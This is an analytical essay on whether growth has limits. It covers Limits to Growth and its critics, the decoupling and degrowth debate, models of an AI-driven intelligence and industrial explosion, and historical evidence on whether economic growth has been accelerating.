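*Beyond the Limits* proposed stabilising industrial output at $350 per person a year and claimed that this would provide roughly European living standards. Nordhaus pointed out that average income in the rich countries was about $20,000. Dennis Meadows replied that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus calculated that this reduced the error from a factor of 58 to a factor of 11.

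### Has the world followed the model?

Several researchers have compared the scenarios with what has happened since. Herrington (2022) began her comparison in 2020 to find out whether humanity was still following the scenario based on historical averages, which ended in collapse. Boston (2022), in *Living Within Biophysical Limits*, reports that updates by Turner and by Randers (one of the original modellers) generally support many of the 1972 assumptions and projections. Even eoinaldo acknowledges that some researchers found a good fit after 30 years, and that the latest update of World3 again ends in overshoot and collapse.

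Such a fit is weak evidence, just as early data can fit an exponential curve and a logistic one about equally well. All the scenarios start with growth in population, industry and pollution, and they differ mainly in what happens afterwards. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the world is heading for collapse. If the observed growth had a 90% chance of occurring in a world heading for collapse and an 80% chance in one that wasn't, seeing it should raise their estimate only to about 22%. Adjusting a model to newer data weakens the test further. The 1992 version, for example, used fewer resources per unit of output because the real economy had done so.

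A better test is a scenario whose turning points have already passed. In the baseline scenario of *Beyond the Limits*, as Nordhaus describes it, food production per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades. Industrial output per person peaks around 2010 and then declines by about 4% a year, which implies a fall of roughly 40% by 2024. Neither decline happened. Clark (2026) reports in *Economic growth is still heating the planet. Is there any way out?* that world GDP per person reached a new high in 2024. GDP isn't the same as industrial output, but a 40% fall in industrial output would have been obvious.

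*The Limits to Growth* called the exact timing "not meaningful" in 1972, so the modellers can reply that they never claimed to know the dates. But then a close match between the data and the early part of a curve isn't very meaningful either. Their dated scenario from 1992 has failed, and their longer-range claim about this century remains open.

*The Limits to Growth* was more accurate on carbon dioxide. Eoinaldo, who is otherwise hostile to the book, notes that it projected a concentration of 380 parts per million in 2000, when the measured level was about 370. The pre-industrial level was 280, so the projected increase was 100 parts per million and the actual increase was about 90. Many of the economists who criticised the book focused on resource depletion and paid much less attention to its carbon dioxide projection.

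The best-known test of resource scarcity is a bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich over the prices of five metals from 1980 to 1990. Ehrlich expected the prices to rise as the metals became scarcer. The prices fell, and he sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon deserved to win on the argument he was making, but ten years of prices for five metals can't settle a question about a century. The result depends heavily on the choice of metal and starting date. Meadows and colleagues noted in 1972 that the price of mercury had risen 500% in 20 years, so a similar bet on mercury in the 1950s would have favoured Ehrlich. Prices also respond to recessions and new mines, as well as to long-run scarcity.

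Mining productivity indicates more directly whether extraction is getting harder. According to Nordhaus, output per hour in the United States rose by 6% a year in copper mining and 4.3% a year in iron mining between 1973 and 1989, but fell by 3.5% a year in oil and gas. Technology therefore easily outpaced depletion in copper and iron during those years, but not in oil and gas.

### Can output grow while resource use falls?

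The debate has since moved from running out of materials to the damage done by using them. Nordhaus's 1992 paper already contains the central calculation. Suppose each unit of output releases an amount v of a lasting pollutant, nature removes a fraction a of the accumulated stock each year, and the stock must never exceed a catastrophic threshold P\*. The largest output that can continue indefinitely is then

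Y\* = aP\*/v.

Growth has a ceiling if v is fixed, but the ceiling keeps rising if v keeps falling. Economists call a fall in v *decoupling*, and Boston distinguishes two forms. In relative decoupling, resource use or damage grows more slowly than GDP. In absolute decoupling, it falls while GDP rises. For example, if GDP grows by 2% a year and resource use per dollar falls by 1%, total use still rises by about 1%. If use per dollar falls by 3% instead, total use falls by about 1%.

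Supporters of "green growth" think absolute decoupling can go far and fast enough, while degrowth advocates doubt it. Boston finds that the two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Both accept that the planet has real limits and that present patterns of production are unsustainable, and many degrowth advocates support further growth in poor countries. He judges that absolute decoupling has so far been limited globally. Clark's figures support this judgment, since both carbon emissions and GDP per person reached new highs in 2024.

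Individual countries have done better. Parrique (2026), in *A response to the Financial Times*, discusses a chart of 30 countries whose economies grew between 2005 and 2020 while their carbon dioxide emissions fell. Parrique, who supports degrowth, doesn't deny the reductions but says they are about ten times too slow for climate targets. *Developed economies are growing while reducing many of their environmental impacts*, a 2026 preprint he also discusses, compares GDP with nine environmental indicators from 1960 to 2023 and finds that many impacts have fallen. But in a passage Parrique quotes, it finds no clear absolute decoupling for energy, nitrogen use in farming or *material footprint*, the raw materials needed for what a country consumes. So absolute decoupling is clearly possible for some kinds of damage, but for total materials the evidence so far favours the sceptics.

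Slower growth would help less than either side tends to imply. To halve its emissions in ten years, a country whose economy grows at 2% a year must cut emissions per dollar of output by about 8.5% a year. The required cut is 6.7% a year with no growth, and 4.8% if the economy shrinks by 2% a year. Degrowth would make the task easier, but most of the reduction would still have to come from cleaner production.

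The argument became much more prominent on 10 June 2026, when the *Guardian* published *We Economists have done the Maths*, signed by Olivier De Schutter, Joseph Stiglitz, Thomas Piketty, Jayati Ghosh, Kate Raworth and Jason Hickel. They called growth a "doomed strategy" and endorsed a roadmap, backed by more than 350 supporters, for ending poverty without relying on growth. They proposed job guarantees, universal public services and debt relief for poor countries, among other measures.

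The article drew fierce criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Pure equality requires labor camps and gulags* (2026) wrongly claimed that the signatories wanted to halt growth. They wrote that many low-income countries still need it and that the real question is what kind of economy is being built, although the article's headline made this misreading easy. Kane's *Degrowth Manifesto* (2026) attacked the article line by line, beginning with its claim that today's scarcity is "manufactured". Eoinaldo makes the most substantial objection, that growth in China and India has lifted more people out of poverty than redistribution has.

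That objection counts against the signatories' claim that growth has failed the poor, but it doesn't show that the same growth can continue without ecological damage. Despite their headline, the signatories didn't calculate how fast decoupling would have to happen or explain why it couldn't happen that fast. They were mainly arguing about who benefits from growth, not whether it has a limit.

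## How could technological progress become explosive?

Neither World3 nor Nordhaus's model allowed technology to speed up its own improvement, and forecasts of a technology explosion start from that possibility.

I. J. Good made the classic argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design an even better one. He concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in Davidson et al.).

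This gives a reason to expect machines to keep improving, but not to expect the improvement to get faster, or even to go very far. Suppose the first machine designs a successor twice as good as itself, the successor designs a machine 50% better, that machine designs one 25% better, and so on, with the percentage gain halving each time. The machines would keep improving forever but never become five times as good as the first. An explosion requires each machine to improve on the last by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

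### The growth equation

Economists have an equation for this balance, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the level of technology and L the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β).

The constant δ sets how productive researchers are. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same number of researchers achieves half the growth rate once technology has doubled.

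With human researchers, growth is steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio, r, is called the *returns to research*. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 0.5 and research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, as it eventually must if the population is stable, progress continues but keeps slowing.

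Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C, and let A be how efficiently it uses them. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so L = C × A. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

If λ is bigger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as technology improves. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows down even though machines are doing all the work. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but it passes 1 at the same point.)

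Here is what happens when growth starts at 2% a year, with the growth rate at each date in brackets:

| Year | λ − β = 0.5 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| 50 | 4 (4%) | 2.7 (2%) | 2.3 (1.3%) |
| 90 | 100 (20%) | 6.0 (2%) | 3.6 (1.1%) |
| 99 | 10,000 (200%) | 7.2 (2%) | 4.0 (1.0%) |

In the explosive case, the formula gives infinity after 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years. If g is the growth rate, its own percentage growth rate is 0.5 × g, so 1/g falls by 0.5 every year. It starts at 1/0.02 = 50 and reaches zero after 100 years, when g becomes infinite. As with any hyperbolic curve, the model breaks down at that date, so the result is not a forecast of infinite technology.

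The hundred-year wait depends on a starting growth rate of 2% a year, but AI software is improving much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts recent gains in the efficiency of AI training at about threefold a year, which corresponds to a continuous growth rate of about 110%. Starting from that rate, with the same exponent, the formula would diverge after 22 months. This is why people who expect an explosion usually expect it to start in AI research rather than in the economy as a whole.

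### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a version of this equation to estimate how much AI could speed up technology in general. Their estimate has five steps.

1. The cost of running an AI system of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running AI grows about 2.5-fold. Together these let the "AI population" grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.
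2. At some point AI research effort equals that of all human researchers. They think this will probably happen within two decades.
3. In the following decade AI research effort grows ten-million-fold on their conservative assumptions, and a hundred-trillion-fold on their aggressive ones.
4. To fit a century of progress into a decade, total research effort has to grow about 600-fold over that decade.
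5. Physical experiments and equipment will hold research back, so they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. The conservative case still exceeds it a thousand times over.

The 600 in step 4 allows for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. A rough check gives a similar figure of about 500. A century of growth at 4% a year multiplies research effort by about 50, and doing the same work in a tenth of the time multiplies it by another ten.

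The conservative case in step 3 assumes that power shortages have already stopped training runs from getting bigger, and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Efficiency then improves 2.5-fold a year and the stock of chips doubles every year. Making a thousand times as many chips by the end of the decade would require a lot of factories. But if chips increased only tenfold, research effort would still grow 100,000-fold, ten times the requirement.

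Their claim that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort is less impressive than it sounds, because it compares percentage growth rates. AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years, so measured by doubling time, AI effort is growing about 80 times faster. Even this smaller ratio would make the change sudden. If AI systems did 1% as much research as humans this year, then at 25-fold annual growth they would do a quarter as much next year and six times as much the year after.

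I expect sceptics to attack the last step, because nobody measured the extra factor for experiments, and MacAskill and Moorhouse simply chose a round number. If half of a ten-year project is spent waiting for results, even unlimited thinking can't finish it in less than five years, so no multiple of research effort could make up for the waiting in such projects.

They reply that with so much thinking available, it would be worth putting the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most informative experiments. AI researchers could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and combine expertise from many fields. They add that the overall pace depends on the average across fields, so rapid progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for no progress in medicine.

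That last reply preserves the headline claim but makes it less significant. A century's worth of mathematics with no new medicines, materials or weapons would be remarkable, but it would change most people's lives far less than the last century did. The estimate strongly supports the idea that the supply of thinking could stop limiting research, but it is much less certain how much faster everything else would then go.

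### Three loops that could speed up AI

Even the conservative case above assumes that chips and algorithms keep improving at roughly their present pace. AI could also take over the work of improving them. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. In the *software loop*, AI writes better training algorithms and finds other improvements that need no new chips. In the *chip technology loop*, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the *chip production loop*, AI and robots do everything needed to make more chips, from mining raw materials to running factories.

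| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about 3 months) | 50% | 12–13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing chips (many months) | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude, or 14 with all the sun's energy |

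An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. "Room" means how far each loop could raise *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. The chances are rough judgements that leave out regulation and war. The chance of acceleration would be about 75% if the software and chip technology loops ran together, and about 90% if all three did.

Software progress would accelerate if r is above 1. Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For chip technology, r has been higher, as each doubling of all the resources for hardware research has doubled computing power per dollar about five times. They expect a lower figure in future, but probably still above 1, because AI would multiply research thinking but not laboratories. Acceleration in chip production requires the weakest assumptions. Twice as many robots can build twice as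 many robots, so growth accelerates if the robots improve their own design at all and resources don't run out.

The range for software leaves room for completely different futures. To see how different, suppose that the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes three months, that researchers don't duplicate each other's work, and that the room for improvement is 13 orders of magnitude, or 43 doublings. The equation then gives:

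| r | Time to a thousandfold improvement | Time to use up all the room |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 19 months | 2.3 years |
| 1.0 | 2.5 years | 11 years |
| 0.8 | 6 years | 2,300 years |

The fastest row overstates the speed of progress because it ignores the months it takes to train each new model. Still, the table shows how much depends on r, which nobody has measured accurately. An r below 1 wouldn't make automation harmless, because a thousandfold improvement in six years is still very fast.

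The estimate of the distance to the limits is even rougher. Training the first AI that matches top human experts might take 10^29 operations, while a human brain performs roughly 10^24 by adulthood. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore reduce the operations needed by five orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues guess that another seven might be possible, with very wide uncertainty. Their summary gives the total as 13 and their tables give 12, but this tenfold difference hardly matters here.

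Based on recent trends, they think a ten-trillion-fold improvement in efficiency would be worth about four jumps of the size that separated GPT-2 from GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. That would be an enormous change for a system that already matched the best human researchers, but it would not make the system ten trillion times as clever.

Because the loops have such different delays, an explosion need not be a single smooth event. Software might start improving explosively within months and keep going. It might improve a thousandfold, then stall for years until new chips and factories are built. Or the software loop might never accelerate, so that the explosion starts slowly and speeds up only when robots can build chip plants. These differences matter politically, because an explosion in software alone would favour whoever already owns the most chips, probably a few American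 companies. One that needed mines, power stations and factories would involve many more countries, including China and the Gulf states.

### How would an explosion level off?

Davidson and colleagues think it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so, about a hundred times faster than in recent years. Ord argues that a singularity requires the time each loop takes to shrink towards zero. By the same argument, an explosion would begin to flatten once the loop reached its top speed.

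Suppose each trip round the loop makes AI 50% better. The first trip takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. With no minimum duration, infinitely many trips would fit into 120 months. But suppose no trip can take less than one month. Trips reach that minimum after about nine years, when AI is roughly 17,000 times as good as at the start. From then on, AI improves exponentially, by 50% a month. At month 120, when improvement would have become infinite without the minimum, AI is about 650,000 times as good as at the start.

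Later the level itself flattens as AI approaches a ceiling. Ord suggests that the ceiling could come from silicon chips, which may be far less efficient than physics allows, or from neural networks, which may not be the best possible algorithms. Training data may also lack some kinds of knowledge. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict a chaotic system very far ahead. An explosion could end at any of these limits, so it need not produce anything close to omniscience.

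He also warns against reading too much into early data. AI capability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after without heading for a singularity, because a curve with a steadily rising growth rate can stay finite at every date. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, so no set of measurements can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the curve's shape.

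Technological progress could be dangerous even without a singularity. Ord points out that if AI made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Good was thinking of machines that become more intelligent, but A in the usual model measures efficiency. Greater efficiency only provides more researchers of the same quality. Ord says the model describes a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

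Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks the gap can make the usual model too optimistic. If only the total amount of research labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, so Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, all of which need doing, and distinguishes progress in *capability*, the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in *efficiency*, how much work it gets out of each chip on those tasks.

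Neither kind is enough by itself. If AI became infinitely efficient at half of the tasks, all the human researchers would move to the other half, which would then limit total research output. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well some tasks can substitute for others, output would rise at most sixfold, or about 370-fold if AI could do 90% of the tasks.

Now suppose that AI learns to do every task but gets no more efficient. If the available chips can do the work of 1,000 people and the company already employs 1,000 researchers, output at most doubles, because the same chips now have to cover more tasks. A self-sustaining explosion on a fixed stock of chips therefore needs returns above 1 for both kinds of progress:

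- Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This is close to the usual r.
- Capability returns are the number of times the human bottleneck loosens by half. More exactly, they count how often the maximum output in the example above doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

To estimate efficiency returns, Tadepalli compares two recent growth rates. The efficiency of AI has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms gives returns of 1.07, just above 1. But estimates vary widely by source. The falling price of running AI models at a fixed level of performance would imply returns of about 1.4. An estimate limited to improvements that don't depend on the scale of training would imply returns of about 0.1, in which case there would be no explosion.

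Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45, which looks comfortably high. The estimate starts from METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a little under half of the gain credited to software. Tadepalli then uses the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to calculate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that humans still do.

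That share seems high to me for real research. METR's tasks stop at 16 hours, so they probably understate how much of the work is far beyond what AI can do now. But even at the lowest value Tadepalli considers, each doubling would automate 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns would be about 1.4.

Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random across their plausible ranges. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of the draws, capability returns in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect what researchers happen to have published. Uncertainty about efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variation in the outcome, more than uncertainty about any other input. Measuring how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of ability would therefore help most in predicting whether an explosion is coming.

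The model leaves out the chips that companies need for experiments, so we can't use it to judge whether a chip shortage would stop an explosion. This may make an explosion look easier than it is. The model also assumes that humans always keep some share of the tasks, and it treats an AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue as merely more efficient at that task. Both of these probably make an explosion look harder than it is.

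### The industrial explosion

The growth described so far is in software and knowledge. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks how fast factories and machines could multiply if AI could do all human cognitive work and control robots. He assumes no other new technology.

Binder's method comes from the economist Wassily Leontief. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from all the others, along with the buildings and equipment each uses. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy must also produce, and calculates how fast all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything. If $100 worth of robots, factories and materials can produce another $100 worth in a year, after replacing whatever wears out, the economy doubles in a year. Binder finds roughly that growth rate using American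 production methods from 2017. With construction delays included, the doubling time is still well under two years.

An automated economy could grow this fast without new inventions because it could invest far more of its output than today's economy does. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody would be available to work in them. If an automated economy reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months and grow 64-fold in a decade instead of a thousandfold.

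Growth would be slower at first, because the necessary robots and factories don't exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise to tens of millions a year within a few years. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that pace, production would pass 30 million a year in five and a half years. But a new industry can easily double while it is tiny. The mature robotic arm industry made about 570,000 arms in 2025, and its production was doubling only every eight years.

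Sudden demand can speed up industrial growth. Epoch AI finds that wars have made comparable industries grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. Those factories had human managers and workers, so the evidence shows what a determined government could do before an industrial explosion, but not how fast the explosion itself would go.

Machines that only copy themselves grow exponentially. Growth becomes hyperbolic if the machines also get cheaper as more of them are built. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to solar panels, whose price has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has risen more than 100,000-fold. The price has halved for about every two doublings of capacity. Suppose the whole robot economy followed the same curve, with its doubling time falling in proportion to its costs. If the first doubling took a year, the economy would mathematically reach infinite size in less than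 four years. Something would intervene before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the fastest possible doubling might take days or weeks, because some living things reproduce that quickly.

Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20 because robots couldn't, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers, since everyone else could move into those jobs. He thinks AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then. The arithmetic is right for jobs that most people can learn quickly. It works less well for a task like maintaining the machines that make advanced chips, which few displaced workers could do without years of training.

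In World3's standard run, growth ended because extracting resources took more and more capital. Binder accepts that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs. He is less worried about minerals, because mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would barely slow growth. If mining became ten times as expensive, it would still take less than a tenth of output. That is a good answer for the first few doublings, but after ten doublings the economy would be using up its ores about a thousand times as fast, unless it needed less ore per unit of output.

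## Has growth sped up over the long run?

Both mathematical models and history give reasons to expect explosive growth. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. If growth has been accelerating for ten thousand years, another acceleration is less far-fetched than it sounds, and the steady growth of recent generations needs explaining.

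### Three attempts to measure the acceleration

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, studied population, because for most of history better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can eventually use an invention. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumed that population expands until incomes fall back to a fixed low level, so that it grows in step with technology. Together these assumptions give

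growth rate of population = c × population.

This is the hyperbolic curve that von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted without an economic model behind it.

Kremer tested it on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Each extra billion people went with population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and this straight line accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Splitting his figures into longer periods gives a less tidy picture:

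| Period | Population at start | Actual growth per year | Growth on Kremer's line, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 million | 0.004% | 0.002–0.003% |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 5 million | 0.07% | 0.003–0.09% |
| AD 1–1600 | 170 million | 0.07% | 0.09–0.29% |
| 1600–1800 | 545 million | 0.25% | 0.29–0.47% |
| 1800–1950 | 900 million | 0.7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| 1950–1990 | 2.5 billion | 1.9% | 1.3–2.8% |

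Population grew no faster between AD 1 and 1600 than in the 5,000 years before, although the later period began with 34 times as many people as the earlier one. The 92% comes mostly from the modern figures, and it drops to 62% when Kremer gives longer periods more weight.

Kremer's other test, which doesn't need modern figures, compares the Old World with four regions that rising seas cut off around 10,000 BC: the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced further by 1500, and they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.85 people per square kilometre, compared with 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. He puts the chance of the five regions falling into this order by luck at 1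 in 120.

This evidence is clever, though the five regions differ in many ways besides size. It also supports the idea more strongly than it supports the equation. To match the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer needs a value of c about six times the one from his population data, and even then he gets only 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas.

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described two million years of world economic output as three eras of steady exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* reports that, by his figures, the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and has doubled every 15 years since the Second World War. Output grew a few hundredfold in each era before the next began. Hanson concluded that this pattern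 "weakly suggests" a new era within a century, in which the economy would double in days.

Hanson had only two transitions to extrapolate from, so "weakly" is the right word. His first estimate, posted online in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), was a doubling time of between one month and four years. *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (Vinding) quotes a passage that gives 7 to 16 days. A drop in doubling time from 900 years to 15 is a 60-fold speed-up, and another of that size would bring it to three months. A doubling time of 7 to 16 days would require a speed-up of between 340-fold and 780-fold.

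Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, went back to a smooth curve but added chance. His data start in 10,000 BC, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion a year (4 million people living on $400 each, in 1990 prices), and end at $73.6 trillion in 2019. Random shocks, such as a plague or a lucky invention, carry forward into all later growth. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), gives the equation, which without the shocks and a term for depreciation is

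growth rate of output = s × output^B.

Growth is exponential if B is 0, and Kremer's line corresponds to a B of 1. Roodman estimates that B is 0.55, so the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles. In his model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years. He doesn't believe output will become infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could someday spike or plunge.

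He shows where the acceleration comes from with a simple example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input, doubling all four. Twice as many workers, machines and skills double output, and better technology doubles it again, to four. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so it adds four units to each input. Each input rises from two to six, and output rises to 36. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this result by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates, whatever the economy produces.

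### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

Scholars have had to reconstruct most of the early figures. Kremer and Hanson both used population estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote, in a line Roodman quotes, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Angus Maddison, a leading authority on historical output, also drew heavily on their estimates for the years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

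Estimates of early output are even more doubtful. Hanson's series came from the economic historian Brad DeLong. In *Estimating World GDP*, DeLong (1998) estimated incomes before 1820 partly by assuming a constant relationship between income and population growth, which Hanson (2000) notes seems to hold for roughly 1850 to 1950. The output series for earlier periods is therefore largely derived from the population series, so its agreement with Kremer's results is not independent confirmation. In his course notes, *The Practice & Scope of Economic History*, DeLong (2026) still calls his longest-run figures "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

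These errors don't threaten the basic finding that growth is much faster than it used to be. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates span five orders of magnitude, far too wide a range for constant exponential growth. Kremer also points out that random errors would make his pattern harder to find, because underestimating population in one period exaggerates growth in the next. But the errors could easily hide whether growth sped up gradually or in jumps.

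Ben Garfinkel raised this problem in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an informal review of research on premodern growth. In the discussion of his review, he calls Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to a hyperbola. He thinks the most likely alternative is messier, with growth in each era following no clear pattern below some rough maximum rate. The choice matters for forecasting because on a smooth curve an economy speeds up simply by getting bigger, whereas if history consists of jumps, the next one needs a cause as important as farming or industry. Two earlier jumps give us very little evidence of when it will come.

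Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B equals 1, even though any B above zero implies that output eventually becomes infinite. This is a fair correction, because growth could have accelerated smoothly even if Kremer's exact equation is wrong. But Roodman's own tests are evidence against smooth acceleration. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was as high as the top 5% of simulated paths. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, while all four values since 1990 were low. He accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that all of them may be over.

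A sudden jump in world growth can have a gradual cause. Another participant in the discussion gives the example of an automated sector that doubles in size every year or two. The sector hardly affects world growth while it is tiny, but once it makes up 10% of the economy it adds about five percentage points, and a year or two later it adds ten. World growth figures would therefore give little warning of the jump.

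### Why did growth stop accelerating?

Modern figures are much more reliable and don't show continuing acceleration. Income per person in the United States has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Kremer notes that growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, with no comparable rise in the twentieth. So the richest economies have stayed near 2% for about 150 years. World output has grown about a hundredfold since 1820. With Roodman's exponent, that increase should have made growth about twelve times as fast.

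The world has also fallen behind the curve. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) describes how the economy's doubling time had been falling almost in a straight line, on course to reach zero in the early twenty-first century. A smooth curve with Roodman's exponent that reaches infinity in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth since 2000 averaged 3.7%. Vinding argues that Roodman's model fits worse over time, with growth since 1980 consistently towards the bottom of the predicted range.

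Kremer's explanation is that people had fewer children once they got richer. In his model, if land accounts for a third of output, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep incomes from rising. When technology improved by 0.02% a year, population growth of 0.06% was enough. Technological growth of 1% a year would require population growth of 3%, which the world has never reached. Incomes therefore rose, and beyond a certain level parents chose smaller families, perhaps because their time had become more valuable or they wanted more education for each child.

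That broke the feedback loop described in Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Output kept growing, but this no longer made the number of inventors grow faster.

This explains the slowdown in population growth better than it explains the steady 2% growth in incomes. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet incomes kept rising at about the same pace. This may be partly because a growing share of people went into research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows about 4% a year, far faster than population. That share can't keep rising forever, because eventually everyone would be a researcher. Roodman thinks economists have no explanation of steady growth as natural as their explanation of acceleration, so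 the last two centuries might be only a pause in the acceleration.

Automated research could restore the feedback loop, as a reader of Alexander's essay suggested. A company with more income can buy more chips and run more AI researchers on them, without waiting for a new generation to grow up. In Roodman's example, output would again produce labour.

History can't show whether growth would then accelerate, because the answer depends on the returns to research, r. Kremer took technology to be growing at 2% a year and population at 1%, which implies an r of 2. That is well above the threshold of 1 for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. But if research effort was really growing at 4%, the same 2% growth in technology implies an r of only 0.5. (A growing stock of chips would make acceleration easier.)

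### How have long-range forecasts turned out?

People have been extrapolating technology towards infinity for more than a century. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and extended the pattern to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Von Foerster similarly projected that population would become infinite in November 2026.

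Forecasters who expected a ceiling have also been wrong. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of singularity predictions, fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected usage to level off at around 72% of people. About 92% of Americans now use the internet, and the share is still rising. Modis had presented the figure as a rough illustration, but internet use should have been an easy case for an S-curve, because it can't exceed 100% of people.

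Modis had a long-running dispute with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects a singularity in the mid-2040s. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but thinks that new technologies keep taking over from old ones, so overall progress stays exponential. Modis thinks the overall trend may be the middle of one large S-curve. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about how long progress will take to level off. If so, more curve-fitting won't settle their disagreement until progress is fairly close to its limit.

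Fisher and Severini conclude that people who expect AI to transform society bear a heavy burden of proof, because they must assume that long-run trends will continue. That is a good objection to anyone who calls a singularity inevitable, but a confident forecast of stagnation also needs an assumption about the future path of growth. A few memorable failed forecasts aren't a systematic record, so nobody can use them to calculate how often such forecasts fail.

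### Does the record point to a ceiling?

Kremer attributes the slowdown in population growth since the 1960s to rising incomes. If he is right, the slowdown is not evidence that food, energy or ideas were running out, even though it looks like the upper half of an S-curve, where growth slows as it nears a limit.

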